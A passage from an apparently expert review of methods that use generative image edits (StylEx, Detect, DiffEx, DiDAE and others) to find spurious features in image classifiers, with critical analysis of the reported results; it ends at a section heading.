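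They kept a channel if the share exceeded roughly 10% in both classes or 20% in one, and adjusted these percentages so that about ten channels remained per classifier. They also required the effects to have consistent directions in the two classes. They excluded 2,048 channels that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes, which left 3,904. Testing those in both directions on 1,000 pictures requires about 7.8 million edited pictures. Detect reduces this number by screening channels with gradients first.

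A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then interpreted the results. The table gives a selection.

| Change in the picture | Classifier's response | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens | Cataract more likely | Known sign |
| Wider retinal veins | Smoker more likely | Known association |
| Larger left ventricle of the heart | Abnormal X-ray more likely | Known sign |
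| Paler eyelid margin | High blood sugar more likely | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| More eyeliner | Low haemoglobin more likely | Confounding by sex and age |
| Thicker arcus (a ring around the cornea) | High blood sugar less likely | Possibly survivorship bias |
| Higher collarbones | Black patient less likely | Possibly confounding by the type of X-ray |

The known signs are positive controls because they show the method can find features doctors already recognise. The paler eyelid margin is more speculative. The researchers aimed to study classifiers with an AUC above about 0.8, where AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The blood-sugar classifier reached only 0.70, so its attributes are weaker leads than those of the chest X-ray classifiers, which scored about 0.96.

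To look for confounding, Lang and colleagues trained most of the classifiers to predict the main label along with the patient's sex and whether they were over 60. They selected channels by their effect on the main prediction, then measured how the same edits changed the other predictions. Adding eyeliner raised the predicted probabilities of both low haemoglobin and female sex. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier may have learned to use make-up as a clue to sex. The test identifies sex as a possible confounder but can't confirm it, because the edit could affect the two predictions separately.

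The test covers only confounders that the researchers thought to label. They had to check the data separately for the collarbone result. Bedside X-rays tend to show the collarbones higher, and the panel expected them to be more common among Black patients, who have higher hospitalisation rates. Higher collarbones would then have suggested a Black patient, but the classifier associated them with White patients. In this dataset, bedside views made up 75.9% of the X-rays of White patients and 68.9% of those of Black patients, which is consistent with the classifier's response. The researchers still call for further investigation.

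The direction of the arcus result was also surprising, because arcus and blood sugar both tend to increase with age. The pictures came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) describes the panel's nine members: two clinicians, a user-experience researcher, two social scientists and the developers of StylEx. The clinicians described each change first, the social scientists added their comments, and everyone reviewed the notes independently before meeting. One expert in each field chose which channels to present to the panel, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This saved time, but it may have filtered out some of the strangest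 features the classifiers use. For some of the other channels, the experts could see the change but couldn't explain it.

Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) stress that the findings are hypotheses and don't establish causes, in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a blog post named after the study. StylEx needs a new generator for each domain, and training one took eight days on four specialised chips in the medical study. It works best on standardised pictures and can perform poorly on varied ones, such as photographs of skin conditions. Later methods based on diffusion models have an advantage on such pictures.

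*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) still uses StyleGAN2, for medical images, but leaves the classifier out. The method learns which factors differ between images of patients and healthy people and swaps only those. He and Gori argue that classifier-based methods inherit the classifier's biases and reliance on shortcuts. That is a good reason to leave the classifier out when studying a disease, but an experimenter who wants to know whether a classifier uses eyeliner needs a method that can reveal that shortcut.

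## Testing a classifier one latent channel at a time: Detect

Editing a single generator channel shows what a classifier responds to, but someone still has to decide whether the response is a fault. In the medical study of StylEx, a panel of nine people made that judgment. Detect gives most of the job to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. Chen and colleagues built Detect as a software-testing tool to get test pictures that make a classifier fail, along with the feature responsible for each failure.

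### Relevant, irrelevant and spurious features

Chen and colleagues classify a feature by what happens to the correct label when it changes:

- A feature is task-relevant if at least one pair of pictures differs only in that feature and has different correct labels.
- It is task-irrelevant if every such pair has the same correct label.
- A task-irrelevant feature is spurious if, for at least one such pair x and x′, |F_t(x′) − F_t(x)| > τ.

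Here F_t is the target logit and τ is a threshold. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, the presence of glasses is relevant and eyebrow height is irrelevant. Eyebrow height is spurious if changing it moves the logit by more than τ.

Relevant and irrelevant features need different tests. Changing an irrelevant feature should leave the classifier's confidence roughly constant, so a large change in confidence counts as a failure. Changing a relevant feature should change the prediction at some point, and the test checks whether that point is the right one.

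No experiment can prove that a feature is irrelevant under these definitions, because a single pair of pictures is enough to prove it relevant, and an untested pair could always do so. Detect instead takes a majority vote over several pictures, which can give a different answer. For example, if raising a channel adds glasses to four faces out of ten and only darkens the other six, the channel is relevant by the definition but irrelevant by majority vote. Detect would then call the channel spurious if it had a large effect on the classifier.

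The definition of "spurious" is also rather broad. One of the spurious features that Chen and colleagues report is glasses frame style. Thinning the frames doesn't change the correct label, so frame thickness is task-irrelevant. But thin frames are weaker evidence of glasses, so a classifier that becomes less confident about them seems to be behaving sensibly. The word "spurious" fits eyebrows and clothing better.

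### Screening 9,088 channels

Detect draws a random code and pulls it towards the average, which makes the pictures cleaner but less varied. StyleGAN2 turns the code into a picture, and the classifier computes the picture's logit for the target class.

Of the generator's 9,088 style channels, 6,048 control feature maps and 3,040 control how the generator converts those maps into colours. Wu and colleagues found that each of these 3,040 changes the picture as a whole rather than one region.

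To narrow these down, Detect estimates how sensitive the target logit is to each channel, and Chen and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. With G for the generator, s for the style vector and s_c for one channel, the sensitivity α_c is:

- Gradient: α_c = ∂F_t(G(s)) / ∂s_c
- SmoothGrad: α_c = (1/N) Σ_j ∂F_t(G(s + η_j)) / ∂s_c, where each η_j is a new draw of random noise and N = 10
- Finite difference: α_c = [F_t(G(s + Δe_c)) − F_t(G(s))] / Δ, where Δe_c is a small increase in channel c alone

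One backward pass through the classifier and generator gives the gradient for every channel. Gradients can be erratic, so SmoothGrad averages them over ten slightly different style vectors. Finite differences also work on a classifier whose internals are hidden, but they need a separate run for each of the 9,088 channels.

The table shows the results on 50 random faces.

| Screening method | Mean drop in confidence | Standard deviation | Runtime (seconds) |
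|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.506 | 1.230 | 5.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.581 | 1.287 | 5.8 |
| Finite difference | 0.062 | 0.385 | 139.5 |

Every standard deviation is more than twice the mean. Most edits probably do very little and a few do a lot, so the mean doesn't describe a typical edit. The gap of 0.075 between gradient and SmoothGrad is also weak evidence of a real difference, because each average would have a standard error of about 0.18 if it came from 50 independent values. Chen and colleagues chose SmoothGrad, which seems harmless because it adds only a third of a second.

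The poor result for finite differences is odd, because with a small enough Δ the estimate should approach the gradient and select nearly the same channels. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible cause is the random noise StyleGAN adds as it generates an image. If that noise changed between runs, it could have hidden the effect of a tiny Δ.

Detect keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top 5 in each of the finest layers. Chen and colleagues chose these numbers because most of the channels that lowered confidence by more than 1 were in the early layers. This leaves at most a few hundred candidates.

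These results don't show how many influential channels the screening misses. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but the edit that follows is large. If a channel has no effect until it has risen by 6, when glasses suddenly appear, its gradient at the start is zero and Detect discards it. Testing every channel in one direction with a full-sized edit would take only about three and a half hours for the 88 faces in the main experiment, at the speed of the finite-difference runs.

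### The edit and the judge

Detect moves each remaining channel by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower confidence. With y_t for the target logit, the step is

δ = −10 × sign(α_c) × sign(y_t) for a classifier with a single logit

δ = −10 × sign(α_c) for a classifier with several classes

Suppose the glasses classifier gives a face a logit of 3, and its sensitivity to some channel is 0.2. Detect lowers the channel by 10. If the response is linear, the logit falls by 2, to 1. In the main experiment, a channel counted as influential if confidence dropped by more than 40% of the original logit. That threshold is 1.2 here, so this channel would count. If the original logit were negative, Detect would raise the channel instead.

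Chen and colleagues set the step at 10 because it makes a visible change without obvious artefacts. They argue that this size suits every dataset because style values stay within a stable numerical range. But individual channels can still vary by different amounts, so a step of 10 might be routine for one channel and extreme for another, which would make the second look more influential than it is. The medical study of StylEx reduced this problem by measuring its steps in standard deviations.

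For each influential channel, Detect gives the vision-language model the original face, the edited face and a mask showing which pixels changed. It asks the model whether eyeglasses have appeared or disappeared, with instructions to ignore lighting and colour. Detect repeats this on several faces and takes the majority answer. If an edit adds glasses and also slightly alters the eyebrows, Detect still treats the channel as relevant.

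Detect labels every other influential channel spurious by elimination, so a model that misses faint glasses will make it overcount spurious features.

To choose a model, Chen and colleagues compared the answers of seven models with those of 69 people, who answered 1,069 questions in total. The models did worse at judging whether an edit was relevant than at saying whether a face had glasses. The researchers picked Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that needs little compute and was among the closest to the human answers on relevance. They didn't use the relevance step for dog breeds, because they consider general-purpose models unreliable at such fine distinctions.

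### Searching for the decision boundary

Detect perturbs the relevant channels a second time and checks whether the classifier's label changes. If it does, Detect uses hill climbing, a trial-and-error search that keeps each improvement, to find the smallest step that still changes the label. The new label may be correct, since the edit may really have removed the glasses. The vision-language model therefore labels the new picture too, and a disagreement with the classifier points to an error.

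Chen and colleagues compare this search with Mimicry, an earlier tool that all three of them helped to build. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, describe how it works. Mimicry generates a picture, finds the classifier's second most likely class and generates another picture of that class. It then mixes the two pictures' codes, w_0 and w_g:

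w′ = κw_0 + (1 − κ)w_g

Each layer has its own weight κ, and an evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities. Mimicry needs only the classifier's output probabilities. Its pictures were significantly closer to the decision boundary than those from two older tools in seven of eight comparisons. But a mixture can change many attributes at once, so it doesn't show which one affected the classifier's output.

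Weißl and colleagues define boundary distance as the Euclidean distance between the classifier's probabilities and an even split between the two classes. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance from (0.5, 0.5, 0) is 0.14. If the classifier is completely certain that a picture belongs to its original class, the distance is 0.71.

The next table gives the average boundary distances that Chen and colleagues report, where lower is better. The simplified version of Detect skips the relevance judgement and looks for a label change among all the screened channels.

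| Task | Detect | Simplified Detect | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.035 | 0.060 | 2.996 |
| Gender | 2.442 | 0.566 | 1.867 |
| Cars | not tested | 0.644 | 0.259 |
| Dog breeds | not tested | 0.457 | 0.422 |

Detect did far better than Mimicry on glasses. On gender, the full version of Detect did worse than Mimicry, and only the simplified version did better. Chen and colleagues suggest that gender depends on broad changes across the face, so restricting the search to channels judged relevant can hurt. Mimicry got much closer to the boundary on cars, perhaps because the car detector only responds to coarse changes. Neither method was clearly better on dog breeds.

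Chen and colleagues don't define the distance in this table. On faces it can't be Mimicry's measure, which never exceeds about 1.22, because three of the entries are larger. The face classifiers give a single logit for each attribute, so these numbers may be the logit's distance from zero. If so, Mimicry's average of 3 on glasses corresponds to 95% confidence, and it had hardly approached the boundary. This may not have been a fair test, because Mimicry was designed for generators that can produce a requested class, and the standard face generator can't. If the car results use Mimicry's measure, Detect's 0.644 is only slightly better than 0.71, the distance when the classifier is completely certain.

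Detect was clearly faster than Mimicry. The simplified version took 1.3 to 3.8 seconds on average, depending on the task, while Mimicry took 12 to 97 seconds. Detect's times can't include all of the earlier screening test, which took 5.8 seconds with SmoothGrad, but Detect would still be faster on every task with those 5.8 seconds added.

Detect's pictures also stayed closer to the originals. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simplified version scored 0.71 to 0.82 and Mimicry scored 0.16 to 0.42. This is largely because Detect changes one channel, while Mimicry doesn't limit how different the new picture may be.

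### Two glasses classifiers with similar accuracy

The main experiment compares two classifiers trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 facial attributes. One is a ResNet50 with all its layers trained on the task. The other is a vision transformer pretrained with SWAG, which uses the hashtags attached to pictures as training labels. Chen and colleagues froze the pretrained transformer and trained only two new layers on top. On eyeglasses, the ResNet50 is 99.70% accurate and the SWAG transformer 99.17%.

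They chose the SWAG model because it is reputed to resist spurious features. That reputation comes from *You only need a good embeddings extractor to fix spurious correlations* (2022), in which Mehta, Albiero and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the output of frozen networks and got state-of-the-art results on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds.

Chen and colleagues ran Detect from 88 random starting points for each classifier and kept channels that were influential on more than one input. "Input" appears to mean one edited picture, since the totals are far greater than 88.

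| | ResNet50 | SWAG transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Influential inputs before selection | 548 | 524 |
| Influential inputs after selection | 415 | 168 |
| Relevant inputs | 329 | 55 |
| Spurious inputs | 86 | 113 |
| Selected channels | 94 | 60 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| Published relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Chen and colleagues define the relevance ratio as the number of relevant influential channels divided by the number of all influential channels. But the channel counts don't sum to the stated totals. The ResNet50 has 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels, which makes 104, but the paper gives a total of 94. The SWAG transformer has 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels, which makes 95, but the paper gives a total of 60.

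The published ratios, 0.65 (68/104) and 0.41 (39/95), use the larger sums. With the stated totals, they would be 0.72 (68/94) and 0.65 (39/60), which removes most of the difference between the classifiers.

A likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues counted a channel in both groups when it was relevant on some faces and spurious on others. That would put 10 of the ResNet50's channels and 35 of the SWAG transformer's in both groups. The majority vote should have prevented this by giving each channel one label. Depending on how a vote would label these channels, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.72 for the ResNet50 and from 0.07 to 0.65 for the SWAG transformer. Those ranges overlap slightly, so the channel ratios can't reliably rank the two classifiers.

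The input counts do add up, and they show a larger difference. Of the selected influential inputs, 79% were relevant for the ResNet50 and 33% for the SWAG transformer. This is better evidence that the classifiers respond to different things, but several inputs may come from the same face or channel, so they aren't independent. The selection also removed 68% of the SWAG transformer's influential inputs and only 24% of the ResNet50's, and the share of relevant inputs might be different among those removed.

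Chen and colleagues conclude that the SWAG transformer relies more on spurious features. It has only modestly more spurious inputs than the other classifier (113 against 86), but far fewer relevant ones (55 against 329). Most of the gap therefore comes from the SWAG transformer responding strongly to fewer edits of the glasses themselves, which is not the same as being easier to mislead.

They suggest that the frozen network may not have adapted to the task. That could be right, but the two classifiers also differ in architecture and pretraining. Training all the layers of the SWAG transformer, or freezing most of the ResNet50, would help separate these explanations. Because of these differences, the experiment gives only limited support to the paper's broader claim that fully trained convolutional networks overfit to local cues and weakly supervised transformers to global ones.

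The spurious features are more informative than the ratio. They included face width, lighting and exposure for the SWAG transformer, and eyebrow height, clothing and frame style for the ResNet50. The eyebrow result has some independent support. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) edited generated faces to test another ResNet50 trained to detect eyeglasses on CelebA, and found that bushy eyebrows were a notable influence. They suggest that the classifier picked up on eyebrows because they sit near the glasses.

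### Comparison with clustered heatmaps

For spurious features, Chen and colleagues use a different baseline, SpRAy, from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). SpRAy makes a heatmap for each picture, showing which pixels contributed to the prediction, then groups similar heatmaps. Ideally, each way the classifier reaches an answer produces its own group. A person then inspects the groups for suspicious patterns.

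This can work well when a shortcut is easy to see. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a dataset of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and everything else is white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clear clusters, one where the network relied on colour and one where it relied on the digit's shape.

On the glasses task, Chen and colleagues reimplemented SpRAy because they had no official code. An automatic criterion suggested nine clusters, but a plot showed a mostly continuous cloud. Many heatmaps highlighted the area around the glasses, which includes the frames but is also close to the eyebrows, so it is hard to tell an appropriate cue from a spurious one using a heatmap. Detect has an advantage here because it can raise the eyebrows and leave the glasses in place.

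Still, the paper gives no score for SpRAy, so its claim that Detect "outperforms" SpRAy is based on inspection. No one knows all the spurious features in these classifiers either, so we can't tell how many each method missed.

Planting a bias in the classifier would solve this. Luo and colleagues planted biases to test ZOOM, their system for editing faces according to text descriptions. They trained an age classifier on 10,000 pictures of young people with a fringe, 10,000 of older people without one, and only 100 each of young people without a fringe and older people with one. ZOOM gave the fringe the highest sensitivity score, and it identified the planted bias in their other test classifiers too. Running Detect on classifiers like these would show whether it finds a known spurious feature and how many other features it reports.

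### The repair test

Chen and colleagues also retrained the ResNet50 on a mix of 80% original CelebA pictures and 20% pictures generated by Detect. They updated only the final classifying layer, for at most 20 passes through the data. The vision-language model relabeled boundary pictures made by changing relevant features, while pictures with spurious edits kept their original labels.

After retraining, accuracy on generated boundary pictures rose from 0.935 to 1.000, while accuracy on the ordinary photographs in the CelebA test set stayed at 0.997. The only evidence that retraining helped therefore comes from generated pictures.

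The test pictures were a random 20% of those that the vision-language model had relabelled. The same generator had made both the training and test pictures, and the same model had labelled them. If the split was by picture, edits of the same face could easily have ended up in both sets. A perfect score might mean that the classifier now handles difficult glasses better, but it might also mean that the classifier learned the quirks of the generator or the labelling model.

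The score also doesn't show that the classifier stopped using eyebrows or clothing. Running Detect again on the repaired classifier would test this directly. Testing it on real photographs with unusual eyebrows or lighting would be better still, especially if people had labelled them. It would also be useful to compare it with a classifier retrained on the same number of unedited generated faces, because some of the improvement may come just from training on generated faces.

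Luo and colleagues report a similar result for ZOOM. Retraining raised the share of edited faces on which their age classifier kept its prediction from 19.5% to 97.4%. Accuracy on CelebA rose from 86.1% to 86.3%. The large gain was again on pictures from the system that had supplied the training examples.

### What Detect adds to earlier work

Chen and colleagues describe their use of StyleGAN for fine-grained control over image features as "a capability not yet explored in prior work". That claim is too strong, given two earlier papers that they don't cite. In 2021, *Explaining in Style* changed StyleSpace channels one at a time and measured the effect on a classifier's logit. ZOOM later edited StyleSpace to test a glasses classifier, passing gradients through both the classifier and the generator.

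Their narrower claim, that no existing method combines test generation with the analysis of spurious features, is easier to defend. With StylEx, people must interpret the changes themselves, and ZOOM requires the user to name the attributes in advance. Detect searches without a preset list and automatically sorts what it finds. Because it screens by gradient, its search also takes much less computation than AttFind's, which matters when testing many classifiers.

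Unlike StylEx, Detect trains its generator separately from the classifier. This is a disadvantage in one respect, because the generator isn't specifically trained to draw the details that the classifier uses. Chen and colleagues start with generators pretrained on faces, dogs or cars and fine-tune them on a few thousand pictures from the relevant dataset. They argue that a generator trained on broader data offers a richer set of features to test. Separate training also lets them use the same generator for several classifiers, whereas StylEx needs a new one for each.

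How much separate training matters depends on the subject. In the StylEx experiments, leaving the classifier out of training made almost no difference on faces, but it meant that no edit could change the diagnosis of a retina. Detect's experiment on glasses uses faces, so separate training should do little harm there. On medical pictures, Detect could report few spurious features simply because the generator can't draw them.

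The relevance ratio depends on the generator too. It counts channels, so if six channels alter the eyebrows and one adds glasses, the ratio is 1/7 even though only two attributes are involved. Another generator might divide the same attributes among its channels differently. The ratio is reasonable for comparing two classifiers through one generator, but it means little as an absolute score.

In the car experiment, the generator draws only cars, so Chen and colleagues assume that no edit can change the correct label and treat every influential feature as spurious. That seems fair for examples such as colour saturation and a bronze tint, but an edit that makes a car look more like a truck could be a good reason for lower confidence. On a large set of car photographs, the detector's accuracy was 78.8% when only "car" counted as correct and 97.6% when "truck" counted as well, because some of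 the vehicles are ambiguous.

A later system, *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), uses a diffusion model rather than StyleGAN to edit real photographs according to written instructions. One test uses the rule that a self-driving car should not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. The researchers first replaced the vehicle ahead and had a vision-language model look for patterns in the pictures that caused failures. Colour was one possible cause, so they then changed only the vehicle's colour, which also caused failures. Blue, green and teal did so consistently, although teal was not on the original list of colours to test.

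This approach can change features that no StyleGAN channel controls, such as a dust storm on Mars, which Mozumder and colleagues also tested. But written instructions such as "make the car blue" and "add a dust storm" have no common scale, so ranking features by their effect is harder than when every edit moves one channel by a known amount.

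## Ranking directions by edits that change the decision

DiDAE, a system by Bender and colleagues, also edits natural photographs with a diffusion model. But it moves along directions in an image representation instead of following written instructions, so each edit has a measurable size.

### Why diffusion models replaced StyleGAN

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by an extra input such as a sentence or a list of numbers. To edit a photograph, the system first finds noise that the model would turn back into that photograph, then runs the steps again with a different extra input.

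StyleGAN works best on one kind of subject, such as a centred face. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses a general text-to-image diffusion model instead, so it can explain classifiers of whole scenes. Adding a tractor or a dirt road to a place raised one classifier's score for "rural", and removing caviar from a plate raised another's score for "fast food".

Their method, DiffEx, has a vision-language model list attributes in a hierarchy, such as "beard" and then types of beard. It applies each attribute s to N pictures. The influence score is the average size of the change in the target logit f:

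I(s) = (1/N) Σ |f(x_i edited with s) − f(x_i)|

The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling, but it also counts accidental changes. If redrawing a picture shifts the logit up or down by 0.5 at random, a meaningless attribute scores 0.5. The search through the hierarchy uses another score, the classifier's average output on the edited pictures, so an attribute that strongly lowers that output ranks near the bottom. The search also never tests a type of beard if "beard" itself ranks too low.

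In one user study, 50 people rated the edits about 3.2 out of 5 for avoiding unrelated changes. In another, participants identified the edited attribute 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx, but the comparison means little because they saw DiffEx's pictures with the attribute's name attached.

Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) describe a different method, also called *DiffEx*. A diffusion model has no ready-made style vector, so they train an encoder to supply one. They learn directions that each make a similar edit across pictures but a different edit from the other directions. They rank these directions much as AttFind ranks channels, by shifting every picture a fixed amount along each direction and averaging the change in the classifier's probability.

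They tested this on microscope images of breast cancer cells, some treated with the drug latrunculin B. One direction removed the cytoplasm and left a single nucleus, while another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept several nuclei. In a second dataset, the drug scatters a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus, and every direction they found reproduced that change, so several directions on a ranked list may represent only one feature.

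### DiDAE's encoder, dictionary and decoder

DiDAE starts with an image encoder that someone else has already trained, and never changes it. For natural photographs this is CLIP, which turns a picture into a vector z of 768 numbers. A public sparse autoencoder supplies the dictionary, a set of 6,144 directions v_k, and gives the picture a coefficient c_k for each. To edit one direction, DiDAE changes only that coefficient:

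z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k

The other coefficients and the part of z that the autoencoder can't reconstruct stay the same.

A diffusion decoder then turns z′ into a picture, using a noise code for details that z does not specify, such as pose, layout and texture. DiDAE records the noise needed at every step to reproduce the original photograph, then reuses it after the edit. The result should be the same scene with one thing changed, though the method does not guarantee this.

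The classifier under test can be a separate network. In the ImageNet experiments, it is a linear layer on top of DINOv3, another image encoder. Like StylEx and Detect, DiDAE therefore tests only visible changes, and it can find only features that the dictionary contains and the decoder can render.

### Proposing candidates with a linear copy

Decoding every direction on every photograph would take too long, so DiDAE first fits a simple copy of the classifier. It records the classifier's margin y_i on each picture i and the picture's projections a_i onto the dictionary directions. It then chooses weights β and a constant b to minimise

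(1/N) Σ (β · a_i + b − y_i)² + λ Σ |β_k|

The second term, a lasso penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The directions with non-zero weights become the candidates.

This screening step relies on correlation. If two features nearly always appear together, the lasso may put all the weight on one and drop the other, even if the real classifier uses the one it dropped. The directions also overlap. Moving one unit along v_k changes the copy's score by

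w · v_k = β_k + Σ β_j (v_j · v_k)

where w is the sum of all the directions times their weights, and the sum on the right runs over the other directions. A direction with zero weight can therefore still move the copy's score a long way, yet DiDAE won't test it.

### How far to move

For each candidate direction, DiDAE records the lowest and highest coefficients in a validation set. It then edits a copy of the picture, setting the coefficient to whichever of these two values brings the copy's score closer to the decision boundary.

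Suppose the copy gives a picture a score of 3, and each unit along a direction lowers the score by 0.5. The coefficient is 1, and its highest observed value is 9. Moving it to 9 lowers the score by 4, to −1, which changes the copy's answer. Bender and colleagues call this a latent flip. If the highest observed value were 5, the score would fall only to 1, and DiDAE would skip this direction for this picture. The general test, with P(z) for the copy's score, is

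|c′_k − c_k| ≥ |P(z) / (w · v_k)|

In the example, the step must be at least 3/0.5 = 6.

Without the limit, counting flips can't separate important directions from trivial ones. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes an earlier version that moves each coefficient far enough to reverse the copy's score exactly. In the example, this would take a step of 12, well outside the observed range. A direction that changes the score by only 0.01 per unit would take a step of 600, but it would still count as flipping the copy, as would every other direction with any effect.

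Another option is to multiply every coefficient by the same factor, such as 0 to remove a feature or −1 to reverse it. But a coefficient of zero stays at zero, so this can't add a feature that the picture lacks. When Bender and colleagues tried such factors on faces, removing a feature barely changed the picture, while multiplying its coefficient by −4 or beyond made the picture look unnatural. The observed range avoided both problems, although this comparison rests on example pictures rather than a measurement.

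The range also seems a better choice than Detect's fixed step of 10, because some directions vary more than others. But one unusual picture can set the end of the range, so the 1st and 99th percentiles would be more stable. A picture already near the end gets a very small step. Keeping one coefficient within its range also doesn't make the whole combination of coefficients realistic.

The decoder can also exaggerate the edit. Diffusion models often use guidance, which compares the model's output with and without the extra input and amplifies the difference. On natural photographs, DiDAE uses a guidance scale of 2, where 1 means no amplification. So a coefficient inside the observed range may produce a visible change outside that range.

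### Two conditions for a verified flip

A latent flip shows only that the linear copy would change its answer. DiDAE decodes the edited picture and counts a verified flip if it meets two conditions:

1. The real classifier gives the edited picture a different label from the original.
2. When CLIP encodes the edited picture again, the intended coefficient has moved in the requested direction.

The first condition catches errors in the copy and edits that the decoder fails to draw. Meeting only this condition counts as an ambient flip. The second condition catches cases where the classifier changed its answer but the intended component didn't move, or moved the wrong way, perhaps because the decoder altered something else.

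Neither condition involves the other 6,143 coefficients. If an edit meant to add railway tracks also removes the train, both conditions can hold, and the method would attribute the effect to the tracks. The second condition also does not depend on how far the coefficient moved, so a tiny accidental shift can pass. An unnatural pattern that misleads both CLIP and the classifier could pass as well.

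Bender and colleagues use a stricter check elsewhere in the same paper. When they remove one number from synthetic pictures of several numbers, they keep an example only if the chosen component and no other switches off. Natural photographs would probably fail that test nearly every time, because redrawing them slightly disturbs many coefficients. A more practical check would re-encode the picture and use the linear copy again to estimate how much of the change in margin came from the intended component and how much from the others.

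### Results on four classifiers

Bender and colleagues ranked directions for four classifiers, then retrained each one to ignore the directions that a "teacher" marked as spurious. The teacher was an unbiased classifier in the first two tests and the paper's first author in the other two. For the retraining, they edited pictures along the spurious directions and added them to the training set with their original labels. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies for each group, where a group is one class with or without the shortcut.

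| Task | Top of the ranking | Average group accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures of numbers | The true number and the planted shortcut | 74% → 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Two animal edits, then three background edits | 57% → 64% |
| Freight or passenger car | Car body, railway tracks, graffiti | 96.4% → 97.2% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Planted water jet | 95.5% → 98.1% |

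The synthetic test gives the clearest result. The classifier had to recognise one three-digit number, and its training data almost always paired that number with another. The directions for these two numbers ranked in the top two of about a thousand, and every other direction scored zero. However, the encoder had been trained to recognise the numbers, so the dictionary was unusually well suited to the task.

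For crocodiles and lizards, changing the coefficient of a single direction within its observed range often can't change the classifier's decision. DiDAE therefore lowered one coefficient and raised another in the same edit. Some of these paired edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass and left the lizard unchanged.

#### Water jets on fireboats

A classifier trained on all the ordinary fireboat and lifeboat photographs was at least 99.6% accurate, which left almost nothing to repair. Bender and colleagues therefore planted a shortcut in the training data by keeping only fireboat photographs on which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and lifeboat photographs on which it was inactive.

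The water jet ranked first, with 444 latent flips, 109 ambient flips and 92 verified flips. About three-quarters of the flips predicted by the copy failed on the real classifier, and another 17 failed the re-encoding check. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had only 4 verified flips, but its 309 latent flips would have put it second if the edits had not been decoded.

This confirms that the method can recover a known shortcut, but the test was fairly easy. The experimenters planted the shortcut using a direction from the same dictionary, so one direction was certain to match it. A natural shortcut might be spread over ten directions, each too weak to change the answer alone.

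As intended, the repair helped most on boats without a water jet, raising accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1%. Accuracy on boats with one rose from 98.8% to 99.3%. Because the test photographs were real, this is stronger evidence than Detect's improvement on generated faces.

#### Railway tracks and freight cars

In the freight-car classifier, which had no planted shortcut, only four directions had verified flips. Two changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the class. Another changed the railway tracks and had 40 verified flips. The fourth changed graffiti, which earlier research had identified as a spurious feature of freight cars.

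The name "tracks" is misleading, because in the edited pictures the direction produces a central view along a receding track and often recomposes the whole scene or removes the car entirely. The classifier oddly labels such an empty track a freight car, but this doesn't show that adding rails beside a passenger car would have the same effect. The two conditions don't exclude mixed edits like this one.

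The repair has the same problem. If an edit turns a passenger car into an empty track, the new training picture keeps the label "passenger car" although it shows no car. The repair also raised average group accuracy by only 0.8 points. Before it, the classifier got only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks wrong. If these are test pictures, correcting that one passenger car would raise the average by about 1.5 points, so the reported gain depends on very few pictures. With so few errors, the shortcut seems to do little harm on ordinary photographs.

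Retraining on edited pictures worked better than deleting a spurious direction from the encoder's output, though deletion is simpler. On a face classifier that used sex as a clue to blond hair, retraining removed 70.6% of the remaining error in average group accuracy, while deletion removed 22.6%. Bender and colleagues attribute deletion's weaker result to redundancy among CLIP's directions.

### Counting flips or averaging drops

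A flip count needs no cut-off for how large a logit drop must be. But like any measure based on label changes, it misses effects too weak to change the answer on their own.

| Feature | Drop in margin on each picture | Average drop | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Feature A matters on every picture, but editing it never flips the decision. Kazimi and colleagues found features in an age classifier that mattered mainly in combination. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone hardly affected the score, but changing both made the classifier score a face as much younger. The eight aircraft latents that Sharma suppressed would also each have a flip count of zero.

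The small number of directions with verified flips for freight cars is therefore hard to interpret. The classifier may use few features, or it may use many, each unable to change a confident answer on its own. Testing directions in pairs helps, but 6,144 directions form about 19 million pairs, so it still requires a shortlist.

Averaging the drop in margin would reveal feature A. DiDAE can't simply calculate this average from the pictures it already has, because it decodes only those on which the copy predicts a flip, so the average would leave out pictures with a weaker predicted effect. For a ranking of influence, I think it would be worth the extra computation to decode a random sample for each candidate and report both numbers.

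### Measuring the whole response curve

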